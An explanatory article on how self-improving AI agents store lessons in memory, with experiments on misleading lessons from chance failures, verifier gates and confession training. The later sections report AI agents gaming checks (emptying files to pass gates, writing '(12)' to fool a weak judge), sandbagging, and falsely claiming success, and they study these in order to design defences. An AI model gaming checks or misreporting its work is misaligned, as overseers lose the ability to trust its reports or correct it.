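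Nakayashiki used the two-tool tasks described earlier to look for a similar error in agents. In these tasks, a model read a lesson from an unlucky run before choosing a tool. The log covered at least 180 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, at the same cost.

The lesson written after the better tool failed raised the average rate at which the 11 models chose the worse tool to 11.6%, from 0.4% with an irrelevant note. With a lesson written after the better tool succeeded, the rate was also 0.4%. The lesson from the failure had this effect only when the latest result was also a failure. After a reported success, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

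In one published case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool failed, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That advice was reasonable during a run, but in the next session the agent applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, described a failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool.

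The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Worse tool chosen after a lesson from a chance failure |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 | 12.5% each |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the table does not show whether the weaker results came from bad lessons or from misapplying good ones.

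Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with a lesson from that success and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons may explain some of the contrast with failures. Nakayashiki used ReasoningBank's, which tell the model after a failure to work out why it failed and how to prevent it, so a model that follows them will look for a fault even when there was none.

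When Nakayashiki instructed the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when he used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the writer to answer that nothing needed to change. He tested these remedies only on failures due to chance, and they might also discourage an agent from learning when a tool has really broken.

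### How much one failure should count

In one sample log from the experiment, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Suppose that before seeing the log, the agent considers every success rate equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a simple estimate for the next run:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (runs + 2)

The estimated reliability is 203/242 (83.9%) for the better tool and 146/242 (60.3%) for the worse one. One more failure lowers the better tool's estimate to 203/243 (83.5%). If the tools' reliability never changes, the better tool would have to fail 95 times in a row before its estimate fell below the other's.

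Nobody would wait that long in practice, because a tool can break. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the better tool had broken just before the failed run and would now fail every time. A broken tool is certain to fail, while a working one fails 16.1% of the time, so

P(broken | failure) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.161) ≈ 5.9%

The chance that the tool succeeds next time is therefore about 94.1% × 83.9%, or 79%, which is well above the other tool's 60%. After a second failure in a row, the chance that it has broken rises to 28%, and the two tools are about equally likely to succeed. After a third, that chance is 71%, and the agent should switch.

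A single failure would justify switching only if the chance of such a breakdown was above about 6% before the failure. This chance cannot be determined from the counts in the log, so Nakayashiki treats a switch as a clear error only where failures were stated in the log to be independent. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those cases, compared with 18.1 where the log had no information on whether failures were independent.

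The experiment covers one lesson, read once by an agent with a long, accurate record of the two tools it was choosing between. Few agents have such a record. Without one, a lesson from a single failure could have more influence, but Nakayashiki did not test this. A tool that works 84% of the time would fail by chance about 58 times in a year of nightly runs, and a reflective agent might write a lesson after each failure.

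Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a lesson has worked. In the banking tests, Claude Sonnet 5 without memory solved about 24 of the 97 tasks per attempt, but solved 40 at least once in four attempts. It could therefore fail a task the first time and solve it later without a lesson. Song and colleagues therefore argue that a self-improving agent should have to do better than the same agent with extra attempts. A correction needs the same caution. The export agent could learn a lot from one run with each date format because the tool treats a given date the same way every time, but with an unreliable tool it would need several runs with each format.

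### Measurements that the agent can change

These inferences assume that the agent can affect a measurement only by doing the work better or worse. If it can edit the test, delete failed cases, choose which results to save, or write to the log, a pass may be as likely after bad work as after good work. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, and the pass is no better evidence than an uninformative claim of success. This can happen without any intent to deceive. An export agent might add a placeholder row to an empty file so that the next program doesn't crash, and the file would then pass a check for at least one row. A read-back has the same weakness if the agent can change the record without doing the work it describes. The sealed audit in the Atari experiments avoided this problem by keeping the test games and scores out of the agent's reach. For the export, the accounts department could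 count the orders in a database that the agent can read but not change, and compare their order numbers with those in the file.

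## Rules for what may enter an agent's memory

The accounts department can check whether that night's export worked by comparing the exported file with a database that the agent cannot change. But the agent still writes the lesson, and it can blame the server. A designer who wants evidence to take precedence over the agent's account therefore also needs rules for the memory. These can govern what the agent stores as fact, who judges the result, and which lessons stay.

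### Recording where each lesson came from

The least strict rule lets the agent store anything, as long as it keeps observations separate from interpretations and links every item to its source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the type of source, the time, the supporting evidence and any later changes. A reviewer who sees only the stored text can judge whether it sounds right but can't check the evidence for it.

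*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives every stored item a role. An observed event comes from a verified recording, and an attributed report comes from an identified person. Interpretations and beliefs keep links to the items they are based on, and a model's guess can enter only as a hypothesis. An item that depends on anything unverified can never become an observed event or an attributed report. Two items count as independent support only if they share no original source.

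Under these rules, the export agent's count of zero rows is an observed event, the accounts department's complaint is an attributed report, and the claim that the server was overloaded is a hypothesis. If the agent repeats that claim in five reflections, it remains a hypothesis because the repetition adds no new source.

He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The rules blocked all 19 unsupported statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler check of source tags let 18 of the 19 through. The test did not involve a language model, so it does not show whether a model would label its own memories correctly. It is safer for the program that receives the tool's output to attach the label, because a model could label its own inference as an observation.

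Links help only if the agent follows them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built WikiTrace, a memory designed to get the agent to do so. A model reads each past run and its verdict, writes a diagnosis and up to three lessons, and links them to the unaltered trajectory. The agent starts each new task with all the lessons. Its prompt instructs it to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. In one case, a lesson written by ExpeL had the agent stop a household task once an object stood beside a lit lamp, even though the trajectory behind the lesson contradicted it.

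Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with links to the sources. Lee and colleagues also found that, of the tasks it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. It failed 9.7% when they reran it without memory, so a failure that follows a lesson is often due to chance.

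The links may explain only part of the improvement. The agent given only the lessons also lacked the instruction to check doubtful ones, and the WikiTrace agent did better even in runs where it opened no source. The method requires storing every trajectory and doing extra reading, mostly on hard tasks, where the agent opened a source in 44% of runs. It fails when the trajectory lacks the fact that would show the lesson is wrong. For example, the export agent's first trajectory contained only the message "export completed".

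### An outside verdict before the agent writes

A stricter rule requires a judge other than the agent to assess an attempt before the agent learns from it. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that practise in unfamiliar software. One model proposes practice tasks, and an actor attempts them by writing programs that operate the software. A verifier inspects the results and the state of the interface. The verifier cannot see the actor's private reasoning or memory, which makes it less likely to adopt the actor's mistakes.

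The verifier returns a verdict with supporting evidence, which the system uses to decide whether the experience enters memory. The actor writes its own lessons and may revise or remove older ones. After practice, the system freezes the memory and gives it to the actor for the real task.

With GLM-5.3 as the actor and Kimi-K3 as the verifier, practice raised the mean score on 82 computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 from 72.0% to 79.0%. The published rates imply that the number of fully completed tasks rose from 31 to 35. On the 67 tasks of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, that number rose from 33 to 34. The baseline had neither practice nor memory, so the comparison does not show how much the verified verdicts contributed. The model that proposed the practice tasks also had access to the target task, which may have made the lessons narrow.

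Verified verdicts did not make every memory useful. Zhu and colleagues normally begin with broad practice and then move to harder tasks. When they skipped the broad stage in a test on four tasks, the agent scored lower on two of them with the resulting memory than with an empty one. The practice also uses a lot of resources. The first stage has a nominal budget of eight projects, and the second continues until the model that proposes tasks predicts no further benefit.

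A verifier can make mistakes, and even after a correct verdict the export agent could still blame the server. Storing the verifier's report beside the lesson would at least let a later reader see that the report did not mention the server.

The verifier also needs a way to withhold judgement. In *MemGuard* (2026), it can label a trajectory a success, a failure or uncertain, and it is instructed not to infer success from the agent's confidence. In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), the system instead asks a model about a claim several times and stores the claim if the average support is high enough. Repeated questions can filter out random errors, but a false belief that the model holds consistently would pass every time.

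### Keeping only lessons that improve results

A system can also test a lesson by its effect on later attempts. In *Live-Evo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent that forecasts real events, such as the winner of a football game. The agent makes each forecast twice, once with guidance from its memory and once without. When the outcome is known, the system computes a Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better.

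For the 30% of forecasts with the worst scores, the agent writes a candidate lesson from the trajectory and repeats the forecast with that lesson. The lesson enters memory only if the score improves, by at least 0.05 in the published settings. Each forecast takes two runs, and the worst 30% take a third, so 500 forecasts require 1,150 runs.

Over ten weeks, memory improved GPT-4.1-mini's average Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, or by 20.8% before rounding. Three other models improved by only 3.0% to 4.5%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more room to improve, but Qwen3-8B also started at 0.19 and improved by only 3.5%. The researchers also tested the system with some parts removed, but they never removed the admission test, so its own contribution is unknown.

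If the system tests a lesson only by rerunning the task it came from, the lesson could pass because it contains the answer. The agent could also find the answer online during the rerun. In a published example, the agent had to forecast a football game, but its search results "confirm the game conclusion" and its reasoning mentions a 33–31 victory. The system filtered searches by date, but the filter may have failed here.

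A useless lesson can also pass the test by chance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the required improvement as statistically significant, but their algorithm compares one new score with one old score. Suppose an agent that solves a task 60% of the time fails once and writes a useless lesson. A rule that accepts any lesson followed by a success would accept this one 60% of the time. If the lesson were harmful and cut the success rate to 40%, the rule would still accept it 40% of the time. Testing lessons only after the worst results makes these mistakes more likely, because an unlucky run is usually followed by a better one.

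A fairer test uses pairs of new runs, one with the lesson and one without, during the same period so that any change in the environment affects both. The table compares a useless lesson with one that raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, assuming all runs are independent.

| Rule for admitting the lesson | Runs | Useless lesson admitted | Useful lesson admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rerun succeeds | 1 | 60% | 80% |
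| One pair, with success only when the lesson is present | 2 | 24% | 32% |
| Ten pairs, with more successes when the lesson is present | 20 | 41% | 78% |
| Ten pairs, with at least 4 more successes | 20 | 5% | 23% |
| 100 pairs, with at least 12 more successes | 200 | 5% | 91% |

Repetition does not help without a margin. Over ten pairs, a useless lesson comes out ahead 41% of the time, because two equally good versions seldom tie. A margin of four successes excludes most useless lessons but also most useful ones. For a useless lesson, the difference in successes over n pairs has a standard deviation of

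√(n × (0.24 + 0.24))

This is 2.2 successes for ten pairs and 6.9 for 100, about three times as many, while the useful lesson's expected advantage grows tenfold, from 2 successes to 20.

If one candidate in ten is useful in this way and the rest are useless, only 13% of the lessons admitted after a single rerun are useful. With 100 pairs of runs and the margin of 12, the share rises to about two-thirds. Few agents can do 200 runs to test one sentence, but a single pair may be enough if the tool is as consistent as the export tool. Spreading the pairs over several similar tasks would also test whether the lesson transfers.

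### Removing lessons that no longer hold

A cheaper approach is to continue the comparison after admitting the lesson. Live-Evo gives each lesson a weight and updates it whenever the agent uses the lesson:

new weight = old weight + (Brier score without memory − Brier score with memory)

The system ranks lessons by their weight multiplied by their similarity to the new task. A lesson that repeatedly makes forecasts worse loses weight until the agent no longer retrieves it. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues kept all the weights fixed, the average Brier score worsened from 0.14 to 0.17.

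All the lessons retrieved for a task receive the same credit, so a bad lesson can gain weight by appearing alongside good ones. The weights also change only when lessons are used, so a lesson that nobody needs for a year keeps its old weight, and one that has dropped out of use cannot regain weight. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with a retrieval score that combines similarity, past usefulness and a bonus for lessons the agent has rarely tried.

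Past usefulness is a poor guide just after a tool has changed, so He and Yu give each item a period of validity, after which the system flags it as out of date. In *Eywa* (2026), the original evidence never changes, but new evidence can lead the system to repair, replace or reject a belief derived from it. Links to the evidence make this easier, because a reviewer who finds a false observation can trace the lessons that depend on it. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the memory system Mem0 loses these links when it updates a fact.

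The export agent could store the tool's version with its lesson about dates and recheck the lesson when the version changes. It would also need to check occasionally for unannounced changes. If the chance of such a change is 2% a month, a lesson left unchecked for a year has a 78% chance of still being right. A monthly read-back would take little effort by comparison. The agent could recheck a lesson that forbids an action by trying that action on a copy of the data.

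### Completion checks that the agent cannot write to

These rules don't help if the agent can declare its own work finished and learn from the supposed success. In *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), each task has a worker, a gate that checks the result, and a budget that limits the number of attempts. The worker cannot write to the gate. The system marks a step as done only after the gate's verdict is recorded in an append-only log, and it ignores the worker's own claim to have finished.

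The operator can also calculate the maximum number of attempts in advance. If later failures can send work back to earlier steps at most R times in total, the maximum is (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' attempt limits. For example, five steps with three attempts each and two permitted returns take at most 45 attempts.

This design guarantees that a verdict exists, but not that it is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own published collection that a worker could satisfy by removing what the gate was meant to check. For example, an export check that looks for rows with the wrong date passes an empty file. A check is also faulty if the worker supplies the answer. If the export agent writes the expected number of orders at the top of its file, comparing the number of rows with that figure does not reveal missing orders.

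After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in a test set. But the researchers had used the same set to guide the repairs, and when they tested a new family of defects, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged outputs. Extra attempts give a worker more chances to get past a weak gate. If each of three faulty attempts had an independent 23.3% chance of acceptance, at least one would pass 55% of the time.

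Writing and testing good gates takes effort, and a strict gate can reject good results. Some requirements also need judgement that a fixed program cannot provide. Bhardwaj and colleagues let a language model judge these only if the work must also pass a fixed check. The model can then reject more work, including good work, but it cannot approve anything that the fixed check rejects.

### Training models to confess

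Better self-reports would reduce the need for outside checks, but models currently predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked them directly how they would behave, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between their answers and their actual behaviour. The models also understated their harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method for training a model to report its own violations. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its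 reward for the answer and earn another for admitting it cheated.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge on tasks that required sentences of particular lengths. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures as training continued. Although the same judge scored the confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

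Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that showing how one cheated is easier than defending a lie. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average once the judge accepts it more than half the time. In their follow-up experiments, training made the model more likely to admit that its bad behaviour failed to meet an objective, but results apparently worsened on a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that it submitted wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

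Barak and colleagues also compared how well a monitor did with a model's confessions and with its written reasoning. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though it did better in some tests. They note that many of the tests measured the influence of a hint or a bias rather than wrongdoing, and that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

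A trained admission is still a self-report. The judge does not know the true answer, so training rewards any account that convinces the judge. A model could admit a small, obvious fault and omit a subtle one if the judge is more likely to misunderstand the admission than to notice the omission. The word-count experiment is evidence against this worry only for faults that are easy to demonstrate. Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have. It did so on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

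The most serious limit for an agent that learns from its mistakes is that it can confess only the mistakes it detects. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. The export agent had not detected that its date format was wrong, so even a fully honest confession would not have revealed the cause.

RetroAgent includes a form of training that relies on outside evidence. After each attempt, the model predicts whether it succeeded, and the system compares the prediction with the actual outcome:

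reflection reward = task reward × (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong)

This trains the model to recognise the outcome but does not test its explanation. If failed attempts have a task reward of zero, the multiplication also leaves the model with no reward for recognising a failure, so it could get every available reflection reward by always predicting success. Rewarding correct predictions of failure as well would remove that incentive.

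### Keeping the agent's account as a hypothesis

An agent's explanation is easy to obtain and can save work even when it is often wrong. Suppose one of 16 steps caused a failure and a reviewer inspects the steps one at a time. In random order, finding the faulty step takes 8.5 inspections on average. If the reviewer starts with the step the agent blames, and the agent is right half the time, the average falls to 5. If the agent is always wrong, the average is 9, only slightly worse than random order. This saves work only if the reviewer inspects the step instead of trusting the agent's explanation. A list of failed commands or a detector such as FaithDetector can narrow the search further.

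Checking every claim can cost more than the errors it prevents. If a check always catches a failure, it is worth making when

P(failure | report) × cost of an undetected failure > cost of the check

In the robot tests by Lyu and colleagues, about 5% of GPT-6 Astra's claims of success were false, compared with 27% of those by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. If an undetected failure is ten times as bad as having to run a check, a claim is worth checking when the chance that it is false is above 10%. The designer should then check Opus's claims but could accept Astra's. But if a claim becomes a lesson and a false lesson spoils 50 later runs, the error is as bad as having to run 500 checks, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. The designer should therefore verify Astra's claims too before they enter memory.

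Some claims have no verifier when the agent makes them, such as a guess about whether the accounts department wants cancelled orders. The export agent can still store the guess as a hypothesis, with a date, a link to the trajectory, and the check that would settle it, such as asking the department before the next export. *Memory as Belief* (2026) similarly lets the model store a warning or a check, but not a positive answer, when every attempt at a task has failed. The export agent could use its hypothesis to decide what to ask, but not to support another lesson.
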